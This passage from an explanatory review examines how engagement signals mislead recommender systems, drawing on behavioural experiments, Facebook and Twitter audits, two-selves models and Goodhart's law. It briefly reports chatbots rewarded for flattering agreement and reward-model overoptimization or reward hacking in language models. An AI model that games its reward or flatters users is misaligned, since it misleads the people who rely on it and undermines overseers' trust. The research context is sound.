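Here *u* is how much the user would value an item, *g* is 1 if the item comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the user's bias, which is larger when the user is in a hurry. The logistic function turns the result into a probability. In an invented example with *u* = 2, the user chooses the item 88% of the time if it comes from their own group. If it comes from outside the group, they choose it 86% of the time with a bias of 0.1 and 77% of the time with a bias of 0.4. A model trained only on these choices would estimate that the user values the item less when hurried, even though *u* has not changed.

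To test this, Agan and colleagues asked people to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. One group had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, while the other had fifteen minutes and a slow clock. The researchers then trained separate ranking models on the hurried and unhurried choices, and tested both on the same set of other participants.

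| Experiment and condition | Extra chance of choosing a film recommended by own group | Extra places in the model's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 981 people, unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | About 1 |
| 981 people, hurried | 3.1 points | 2.7 |
| 753 white men, unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 |
| 753 white men, hurried | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 |

The experiment with 981 people fits the theory well. Time pressure roughly doubled the favouritism in people's choices, and the model trained on the hurried choices favoured their own group more. The experiment with white men fits less well, because the men's choices showed no clear favouritism and no increase under time pressure, yet the models ranked the men's own group higher. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages over many noisy choices, which makes a small bias visible. That can happen, but a model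 can also learn a chance pattern in its training data and apply it consistently, so a clear bias in the ranking doesn't prove that the people had one.

### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues then compared two parts of Facebook, the News Feed and "People You May Know", its list of suggested friends. They reasoned that people react quickly to posts in the News Feed but think harder before adding a suggested friend. A survey of 300 users supported this, though the difference was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations on a combined measure of deliberation.

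For the main audit, 662 American users shared their screens on a video call. Staff went through the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed, recorded the apparent race of each friend who had posted, and asked how much the user wanted to see each post, from 1 to 7. With 436 of these users, they also went through the first 60 suggested friends and asked how familiar each person was.

Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. That is a small shift in a list of 60, but in a version of the analysis that used the raw ratings, having an author of the user's race raised a post's rank as much as an extra one and a half points on the seven-point scale. The friend suggestions showed no detectable favouritism, and the estimate was precise enough to exclude an effect above 0.19 places.

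The researchers repeated the audit in India with about 200 users, comparing Hindus and Muslims. Posts by friends who shared the user's religion ranked 1.11 places higher. Suggested friends again showed no clear difference, though a moderate one could have gone undetected in the smaller sample.

Facebook's two systems differ in many ways besides how quickly people use them, so the audits cannot show that haste caused the difference. Also, if users privately preferred posts from their own group but did not want to admit it in their ratings, the News Feed would look biased when it was only matching their real preferences. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race, and that the same reluctance should have affected answers about suggested friends. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because staff asked how familiar those people were, and users have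 less reason to misreport familiarity than preference.

### Reflexive likes and considered replies

The evidence doesn't support treating attention signals as automatic and approval signals as deliberate. Writing a reply takes more thought than tapping a heart, yet on X, replies fitted people's values worst. A person can carefully write an attack on a post they wish they had never seen. In a survey of 576 adults, Agan and colleagues found that people considered some actions on the same platform much more carefully than others, and they count commenting among the less automatic actions.

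People's likes and comments seem to favour their own group more than their considered ratings do. Among the ten posts that the American Facebook users most wanted to see, 44.7% came from their own racial group, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts that Facebook showed. For about a hundred users, the team also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on, and 59.9% of those came from their own racial group. Part of the increase comes from Facebook's ranking, since people can only react to what they see. Politeness may also contribute, if people feel obliged to like a cousin's holiday photos.

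The distinction between attention and approval is a rough guide to what an action shows, but it doesn't reveal how much thought went into the action. Approval also may not last. A person can like a joke at a colleague's expense and regret it by the evening. Training chatbots on thumbs-up ratings has the same weakness, since it can reward a reply for agreeing with the user.

### Surveys

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems, but the answer depends on the question. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to choose the ones based on what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more. But they thought their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.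 Surveys about enjoyment and surveys about time well spent would therefore favour different recommendations.

People also use rating scales differently. In the Facebook audit, Black participants tended to give higher ratings, so Agan and colleagues compared each rating with that participant's own average. A platform that averaged raw scores across users would favour posts that happened to reach generous raters.

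Surveys can still identify preferences that are not apparent from behaviour. Milli and colleagues, who also tested a Twitter timeline ranked by users' stated preferences, found that people were less likely to want the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected. But platforms get few survey answers, while they can record clicks and viewing time on almost every visit.

| Signal | What it records | Bias it rewards | Strength of the evidence |
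| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click | What the headline or picture led the user to expect | Curiosity, and sometimes alarm | Mixed for alarm, despite large experiments; for curiosity, mainly Facebook's testimony |
| Dwell time | How long the item held the user | Shock, confusion, sheer length | An experiment supports the pull of sensational posts; confusion is a reasonable guess |
| Reply | That the user had something to say | Disagreement | Moderate: few replies in the X study, but Bier confirmed the effect |
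| Share or repost | What the user wants others to see | Group identity, hostility to opponents | Good that reposts fit the user's values; less direct for hostility |
| Like or thumbs-up | A quick endorsement | Agreement, favour towards one's own group, flattery | Good for agreement; suggestive for group favouritism; evidence on flattery comes mainly from chatbots |
| Survey answer | A judgement on the question asked | Wording effects, the wish to look good | Good that different questions favour different items; the wish to look good is hard to rule out |

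## A model of users who stay longer than they want to

A platform could keep people longer than they want to stay even if it cared only about their happiness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

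The company in the model wants its users to be happy, but it observes only how long they stay, so it treats long sessions as a sign of happiness. Even a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed purely for the user's benefit would make the same mistake if it had the same data.

### Two selves

Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if it likes the item, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the app and, whenever the impulsive self is not engaged, whether to leave. Conflicts between impulse and reflection seem to be common. *SwitchTube* (2026), which tests a video interface for people who want to commit themselves in advance, cites a study in which people reported failing to resist media use 76% of the time, the highest rate for any temptation.

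The model has four quantities:

- Value, *v*, is the average worth of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- The outside option, *W*, is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- Span, *q*, is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- Pull, *p*, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self and so carries the user on to the next. The paper's own word is "moreishness".

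A session has a wanted part and an overrun. In the wanted part, the user sees one item for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of items is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*), and each is worth *v* − *W* more than the alternative.

The overrun begins if the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self has not. It lasts for *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these costs the user *W*, because the reflective self gets nothing from the item and misses whatever else it could be doing. Adding the two parts gives

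expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self foresees the overrun. If expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and both utility and session length are zero.

### Longer sessions until the user quits

Suppose that *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9. The reflective self then wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. If the platform changes only the pull of its content, the formulas give these results:

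| Pull | Overrun (items) | Session length | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| More than 5/6 | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

The wanted items produce a surplus of 5, and each extra item the user views uses up 1. More pull lengthens sessions, and the user keeps visiting until the surplus is gone. Engagement is therefore greatest where utility reaches zero.

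A company that tested increasingly absorbing content would see sessions grow from 10 items to 15, and every test would look like an improvement, but it would then lose the user altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who they say are often among the heaviest users. They present this as a familiar observation and give no data on it.

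The sudden drop applies to a single person, but in a population, people with better things to do would leave first. In the example, users stay at a pull of 0.5 if their outside option is worth less than about 1.36 per item, but at a pull of 0.8 they stay only if it is worth less than about 1.07. Total use could fall gradually as the pull increases, or even grow for a while if longer sessions made up for the departures.

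### When pull and value rise together

More absorbing content is often also better. Suppose that value rises with pull, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, and everything else stays the same. Utility is 5 with no pull, rises to 6 at a pull of 0.5, and falls to 4.2 at 0.8. It again reaches zero for the most engaging content, which has a pull just under 0.9 and keeps users for 18.6 items. A platform that lengthens sessions therefore makes its users better off until pull reaches 0.5, and worse off after that.

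Value does not appear in the formula for session length, so the platform cannot see the difference. Here are four changes that each lengthen the average session from 10 items to 11:

| Change | Pull | Span | Value | Utility (was 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More pull | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4 |
| More pull and more value | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0 | 0.909 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
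| Longer-lasting interest, less value | 0 | 0.909 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

The last row could describe a series of instructional videos that stretches ten minutes of advice over an hour. Users would have preferred one short video, even though they aren't watching on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximizing session length can fail users only through excess pull or this sort of padding. They also prove that if all the content has little pull and roughly equal value, maximizing session length gives users nearly the best result available. Their conference poster illustrates harmless optimization with calculus tutorials, where the one with the most views might simply be the best.

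### Data that could separate the cases

A company could survey users about their sessions and compare their satisfaction across versions of its feed. If changes that lengthen sessions also lower satisfaction, the company should rely less on session length.

Comparing long and short sessions within one feed can be misleading about the effect of pull. In the first example, with a pull of 0.5, sessions of 20 items have an average utility of about 8 and sessions of 10 items about 3. People who stay long are mostly those whose interest lasted, so satisfaction rises with session length even though pull lowers the average user's utility by 1 unit. The longest sessions become steadily worse only when pull exceeds span.

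A survey could also ask how many items people had wanted to see. If they wanted 10 and saw 14, the overrun is 4, which implies a pull of 0.8. But a company should not simply minimize the overrun, because it is also zero when nobody visits, and in the example where value rises with pull, users are best off with an overrun of one item.

Some behaviour also helps show why users stay. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, pull has probably increased. Some later recommenders infer utility from return visits. Breaks in the feed offer another test because they give users a chance to reflect and leave. If many people leave at a break, they were probably staying on impulse.

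Breaks can also raise or lower welfare, depending on the pull. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten, at random, with a break that has no pull or value and leaves the user's interest unchanged. At a pull of 0.8, utility rises from 1 to about 1.3. At a pull of 0.5, it falls from 4 to about 3.1, because the breaks take up time and there was little overrun to prevent.

Pull depends on the app as well as the content. Autoplay raises it by starting the next video before the reflective self regains control. In a survey of 120 American users, *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao et al., 2021) found that autoplay and recommendations mainly weakened users' sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. More suggestions also raise pull. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, the chance of at least one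 such click is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten.

### How much the assumptions matter

The model treats items as independent draws from an unchanging mix, so their order makes no difference. Order probably does matter in real sessions. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a user study with a pool of 1,000 popular short videos. People stayed longer when the page showing each video recommended similar ones, which suggests that one video can increase the pull of the next.

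The basic model also has no gradual boredom, since the reflective self is either interested or finished. Kleinberg and colleagues work out a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. As pull increases, the reflective self plans to leave earlier, so session length repeatedly rises and then drops suddenly. These drops would give a company that tracks session length some warning before the user quits.

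The most doubtful assumption is that users foresee how their sessions will go. They must know how worthwhile a visit usually is, though they need not know *p* or *q*. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people substantially reduced their use when they could limit their future screen time, which suggests that they anticipate some loss of control. But the researchers also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. In their model, self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

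Users who underestimate pull do not quit when utility reaches zero. In the first example, a user who expects a pull of 0.5 when it is really 0.9 expects a utility of 4 but gets −4 from a session of 19 items. Foresight protects users in the model, and without it, maximizing engagement can leave them worse off than if the platform did not exist.

Finally, Kleinberg and colleagues count only what the reflective self values, so an hour of silly videos that the user enjoyed but had not planned is a pure loss. If each item of overrun gave enjoyment worth half the outside option, utility where sessions are longest would be 2.5 instead of 0. The experiment on ideal preferences described earlier gives some reason to count such enjoyment, since people enjoyed recommendations less when these were based on what they wished they wanted. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) side with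 the reflective self and argue that policymakers should consider measures that help people act on their long-run preferences.

### Threat as one source of pull

Kleinberg and colleagues use chips and celebrity gossip as examples and do not discuss threat. Threatening content fits their model if it keeps people moving to the next item when they would rather stop. Lerman's argument about quick emotional reactions gives some reason to expect that it does.

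But threatening content could affect the other quantities too. Some of it, such as a flood warning, has high value. An unfolding emergency can increase span, because people have good reason to keep reading. Some people close the app when the news upsets them, so it has less pull on them.

The evidence on clicks, dwell time and replies does not settle which effect is largest, because it measures reactions to a single item, while pull concerns what the user does next. A platform could compare the pull of threatening items and similar calm ones by inserting breaks at random after both. If the breaks increased departures more after the threatening items, those items probably had more pull. But a platform that maximized session length would favour threats only if they also had more pull than other content, such as gossip, puzzles and pet videos.

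### Temptation and the choice of what to watch

Kleinberg and colleagues' model is about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, study which item people choose. Each item has an enrichment, *e*, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation, *t*, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

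choice score = *λe* + (1 − *λ*)*t*

Here *λ* is the weight that the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The options always include something outside the platform. The examples below follow the paper, with invented numbers and *λ* = 0.25:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video lecture | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Cat video | 2 | 6 | 5 |
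| Outside: gambling | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Outside: studying for an exam | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Recommending the lecture to the gambler achieves nothing, because gambling has a higher choice score. The science show is the best recommendation, but adding the cat video next to it would reduce the user's enrichment from 5 to 2. An extra suggestion can therefore do harm in this model, whereas in ordinary recommender theory it can't, since the user can ignore it.

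For the student, the science show is a bad recommendation because it replaces studying. The best option is to recommend either the lecture, which the student will ignore, or nothing. Since gambling and studying have the same choice score, a platform that has data only on what people choose cannot distinguish the gambler from the student.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for what the user might do instead. In simulations with 1,000 users, this strategy beat rankings by clicks, ratings, temptation alone and enrichment alone. But when the platform's content was better for users than the alternatives, ranking by clicks gave them more enrichment than ranking by ratings did, because it kept them away from those alternatives.

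Another test used 32 million film ratings from the site MovieLens. The site had no record of which films people had seen recommended, so the researchers simulated people's choices and assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone. The strategy performed best again, but the simulation was based on the researchers' own model. They also caution that their results apply better to YouTube and Netflix than to X or Facebook, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears. A frightening headline in a feed therefore has much of its effect before the user chooses anything.

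Anwar and colleagues deny that their recommender is paternalistic, arguing that it only chooses which of the user's selves to serve. They suggest letting users choose at the start between it and an engagement-based recommender, and predict that users would always choose theirs. This is only partly reassuring, because the user's reflective self would be making that choice.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies similar reasoning to outings. Its recommender suggests a trip only when it is likely to be worth the travel. In a simulation, the share of people left worse off by recommendations was roughly 30% lower than with an ordinary recommender.

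### What it takes to steer the algorithm

Users can also refuse tempting items so that the algorithm learns to show them something else. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the two-selves model to examine when this is worthwhile. The reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. A user who refuses a tempting item gives up whatever it would have given them, and benefits only through better recommendations later.

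If other users' tastes make the tempting item the algorithm's default, refusing is worthwhile only for a user who looks ahead by more than

*r*(good) / (*r*(good) − *r*(tempting))

steps, where *r* is the reward that the user gets from each kind of item. With rewards of 10 and 8, the user must look five steps ahead. With rewards of 10 and 9, it takes ten, because each better recommendation gains less. Users with shorter horizons engage fully with the tempting item, and the algorithm keeps showing it.

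A button that lets users signal disinterest with little effort makes this easier. If the tempting item holds the user twice as long as the good one, and pressing the button takes almost no effort, the required horizon in the first example falls from five steps to three. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, so a real user would probably need more patience.

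## Engagement as a proxy for the intended goal

AI alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to do what people intend, often use recommenders as an everyday example of a system that pursues a proxy instead of its designers' goal. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, criticized popular feeds for optimizing clicks, time spent and other metrics that are easy to measure and improve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, call content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of the harm such proxies do.

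In the two-selves model, the company mistakes long sessions for user happiness. The alignment literature describes several other mistakes of this kind and explains why stronger optimization can make them worse. Critics of this literature doubt that such cases should be called mistakes.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law began as the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

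Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. Every proxy contains some error, so the items with the highest scores tend to have large errors in their favour. Suppose that a post's engagement score equals its value to the user plus unrelated noise, and that value and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A post that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points above average in value. The other 2 points come from noise, such as accidental taps, a misleading thumbnail or luck. The post is still likely to be better than average, so ranking by engagement does no harm in this case.

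Occasional enormous errors can change that. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of goal and error, and shows that the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. BuzzFeed's list may have been an outlier of this sort. People mostly see top-scoring posts, so a proxy could look reliable across all posts and still be misleading for the ones they see.

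Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves a system outside the range in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Among posts with up to thirty comments, more comments may well indicate a better conversation. A ranker that learns this pattern will favour posts likely to get thousands of comments, and many of those posts may be hostile arguments. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than selection on noise because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

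Optimizing a proxy can also fail because the proxy tracks the goal without causing it, a problem called causal Goodhart. For example, long comments may predict retention only because the people who write them have friends on the app. If the company uses a pop-up to solicit comments, it gets more comments, but users don't gain friends, so retention need not improve.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. For example, a creator might end every post with an empty question because replies raise the post's rank. Manheim and Garrabrant compare adversarial Goodhart to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which British officials offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

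*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that selection on noise doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair for feeds with well-behaved noise, where ranking by engagement still helps. None of the four mechanisms in the taxonomy is specific to threatening material, which benefits from them only if it gets more engagement than its value to users warrants.

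### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when an objective omits something people care about. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The designer gives the system an objective that covers only some of these attributes, and the system optimizes it as far as it can.

Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, the squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table follows such a feed from an invented starting point, a chronological ranking with high diversity and well-being:

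| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, when a little attention to revenue or engagement quality adds seven times as much utility as the same amount of attention to diversity. By the middle stage, the returns are equal and utility reaches its maximum. After that, the proxy keeps rising while users' utility falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss of utility whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

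They then prove a general theorem. If the objective never changes and omits at least one attribute, the system will eventually push true utility below any given level, whatever optimization method it uses. This requires two conditions:

1. Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns to every attribute are the usual reason for this.
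2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The second condition limits what the theorem implies for feeds. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, so utility falls no further than 14.1, and a feed that started with a utility of 12 would still end higher. An individual user's utility also has a floor, since anyone who finds the feed worthless can quit. The community's utility may not have one, because people who have never opened the app still have to live with neighbours who use it.

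The theorem also gives little reason to expect a feed to favor threatening posts. In the model, every attribute uses up resources, so any attribute left out of the objective is reduced to free resources for the others. In a real feed, calm posts might get as many clicks as frightening ones, in which case leaving calm out of the objective would do little harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the system leave unchanged any attributes the objective omits, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. The second is to keep revising the objective, each time including the attributes that people currently care about most. They prove that revision brings steady improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In the example, revenue and engagement quality were the right proxy at the start, but the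 designer erred by keeping it after the middle stage.

### When the proxy rises and the true score falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Developers who tune a chatbot on human ratings often train a reward model to predict those ratings, then train the chatbot to score well on it. Checking the results against real people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the results.

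The team then optimized answers against the small models. The simpler of their two methods generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as a feed keeps the best few of several thousand candidate posts. As *n* grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. This formula described the large model's score:

true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

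Here *d* is how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score first rises at a rate *α*, and *β* determines how quickly that gain shrinks. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to 60,000.

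Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, because well-behaved noise can't produce one. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that tune a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

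More training data raises the best achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest models, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Their theory implies that developers should let *d*² grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

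These experiments cover only part of the problem with feeds. They measure the gap between a learned model and the judgements it was trained on. On a social network, the equivalent is the gap between predicted and actual clicks, which a platform can check in its logs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not capture a second gap, between people's recorded judgements and what they really want. Critics of engagement ranking usually have this second gap in mind, and collecting more click data will not close it.

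### Predicting behaviour while hoping to learn a mental state

*The Inversion Problem*, by Kleinberg and colleagues, compares behavioural data with sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound pulse takes to return, but the commander wants to know how far away the other ship is. Physics connects the two through the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. A platform that records clicks but wants to know what people value needs a similar connection from psychology, and without one it treats what people click on as what they value.

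Predicting clicks more accurately does not help a system distinguish useful posts from alarming ones. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of clicking on each of two posts, one because it is useful and the other because it is alarming. A perfect predictor assigns both posts a probability of 10%. Unlike the error in extremal Goodhart, this mismatch between clicks and usefulness exists before any optimization.

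The problem also occurs outside feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies suggesting that radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program trained to predict their diagnoses will learn the errors caused by fatigue as well as the expertise. Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that people explore less than they would like to, so a recommender that learns from past choices underestimates how much variety they want.

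Some researchers suggest comparing automatic actions with more deliberate ones. If people click on a kind of post constantly but seldom read to the end, the clicks probably overstate its value. A platform can also survey a small sample of users and apply the results to similar people and posts. Even a partial correction can help. Search engines improved their rankings by correcting for people's tendency to click on top results partly because of their position.

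In their view, adding more objectives is not enough because an algorithm cannot balance a goal that its data don't measure. They know of no formal technique that combines psychology and machine learning to solve the general problem.

### A mistake or a conflict of interest

These accounts assume that someone wanted something other than engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that if the deeper goal is to maximize engagement, "there is no problem".

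One objection is that engagement is the goal itself rather than a proxy, and there is an obvious commercial reason to think so. ProMarket explains that user actions are a reliable sign of attention, which platforms make money from through advertising. A common definition of alignment also supports this objection. jasmi.news quotes Paul Christiano, who pioneered language model alignment at OpenAI, as calling an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. By that definition, a ranker that maximizes engagement for a company that wants engagement is aligned, though users may still have a complaint against the company.

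*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a system can serve its operator perfectly and still do harm. It describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics in the recommender, daily active users in the company and quarterly revenue in the market. It concludes that institutions need to be aligned as well as software.

The objection is partly right, but a company can have more than one goal. A company that wants retention but ranks posts by predicted engagement is using a proxy for its own goal. Facebook's old weight for angry faces looks like a mistake, since removing it did not reduce activity. Zuckerberg's reluctance to reduce the boost for reshare chains looks more like a conflict of interest. Even then, he may have misjudged what the company needed because he relied on the interaction measure.

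The conflict between engagement and user benefit may also be smaller than it appears. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a system that repeatedly suggests items to a user and adapts as it learns. A policy designed with the user's utility in mind came close to the best possible utility while giving up very little engagement. The model is deliberately simple, but it shows that a company can miss large benefits to users even when providing them would barely reduce engagement.

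If the problem is a mistake, the remedy is better measurement, which companies have their own reasons to adopt. If it is a conflict of interest, companies will use a better measure only as far as it is profitable, so pressure has to come from regulators, competitors, or users who can leave or choose a different ranker. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) tested competition in a toy simulation. Recommenders that maximized engagement usually left the simulated society worse off than aligned ones did. Competition between recommenders usually left it better off than engagement maximizers or no recommendations did. This is weak evidence that competition would help in practice, because real competitors might fight harder for attention.

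### Goals that nobody agrees on

Another objection is that there may be no intended goal for engagement to approximate. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* reports that "credibility" and "diversity" are hard to translate into terms an algorithm can use. A journalist on one of the panels it describes said that journalists' own confusion about standards had "only travelled downstream to platforms". Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, but add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

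This makes reform risky. In a discussion of recommender alignment, the researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether anyone could predict if a change would help or harm without first identifying a clear problem. Vendrov came to agree that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative".

People can recognise a particular failure without agreeing on a complete goal, as Facebook and its users did with clickbait. Agreement is harder to reach on political and threatening posts, because some readers see scaremongering where others see a timely warning.

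If this diagnosis is right, the remedy is mainly procedural. Platforms could let users set their own priorities, consult the people affected and state openly which values they have chosen. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how companies already build some values into recommenders by training classifiers on human-labelled examples. Edelman and colleagues want richer models that separate lasting values from fads and addictions, but say these are still mostly theoretical.

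### Proxies that are good enough

A flawed proxy may also do no harm over the range in which a company uses it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, optimizing the proxy raised utility from 16 to 20 before utility began to fall. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that designers can usually correct the objective. Their proofs of catastrophe apply to extremely capable systems, and the same imperfect objectives produce valuable outcomes when capability is limited by the right amount. A ranker that can only reorder existing posts is far less capable than the systems in those proofs.

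Platforms struggle to tell when they have optimized for engagement too far. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the large model to check against. Engagement rises both before and after the peak, so engagement data alone cannot show where it is. The safe range also shifts as rankers improve and creators learn what ranks well.

The remedy is to limit how hard the system optimizes for engagement and to check the results with a separate measure. The satisfaction surveys that could expose excess pull would also work for this, if the platform compared feeds that give predicted engagement more or less weight in ranking posts.

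## Audits of what engagement ranking amplifies

Companies can test a feed by changing it for some users and surveying them. Outside researchers can seldom do this, so they run audits, comparing what a ranking algorithm shows people with what a simpler rule would have shown them. Some audits of Twitter provide direct evidence that engagement ranking can amplify hostile posts, but audits of other platforms, and of Twitter at other times, suggest that it doesn't always.

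### How an audit works

To audit a feed, researchers collect the posts it shows a user and a baseline set of posts for the same user at about the same time. The users, hired raters or a language model label both sets for properties such as anger or toxicity, and the researchers compare the results.

The usual baseline, a reverse-chronological feed, controls for the accounts the user follows and for the news of the day, but it favours accounts that post often. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that the most active tenth of the accounts its participants followed wrote more than half of the tweets. Past ranking also affects the baseline. Milli and colleagues point out that people follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed, and that authors may learn to write what the algorithm rewards. If so, a chronological feed contains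 some of the anger the algorithm encouraged, and the audit underestimates the total effect.

*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) explains why an auditor who looks only at the posts people saw can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose quality and engagement are unrelated among all available posts, but the platform penalizes low quality. A poor post then reaches the feed only if it is unusually engaging. Poor posts in the feed will therefore have more engagement than good ones, and an observer might conclude that poor quality attracts people.

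### Twitter in February 2023

Milli and colleagues ran their audit over two weeks in February 2023. The 806 participants, all in the United States, installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and covered the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets were in both feeds.

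The participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The team collected 1,730 pairs of feeds, some from people who took part more than once.

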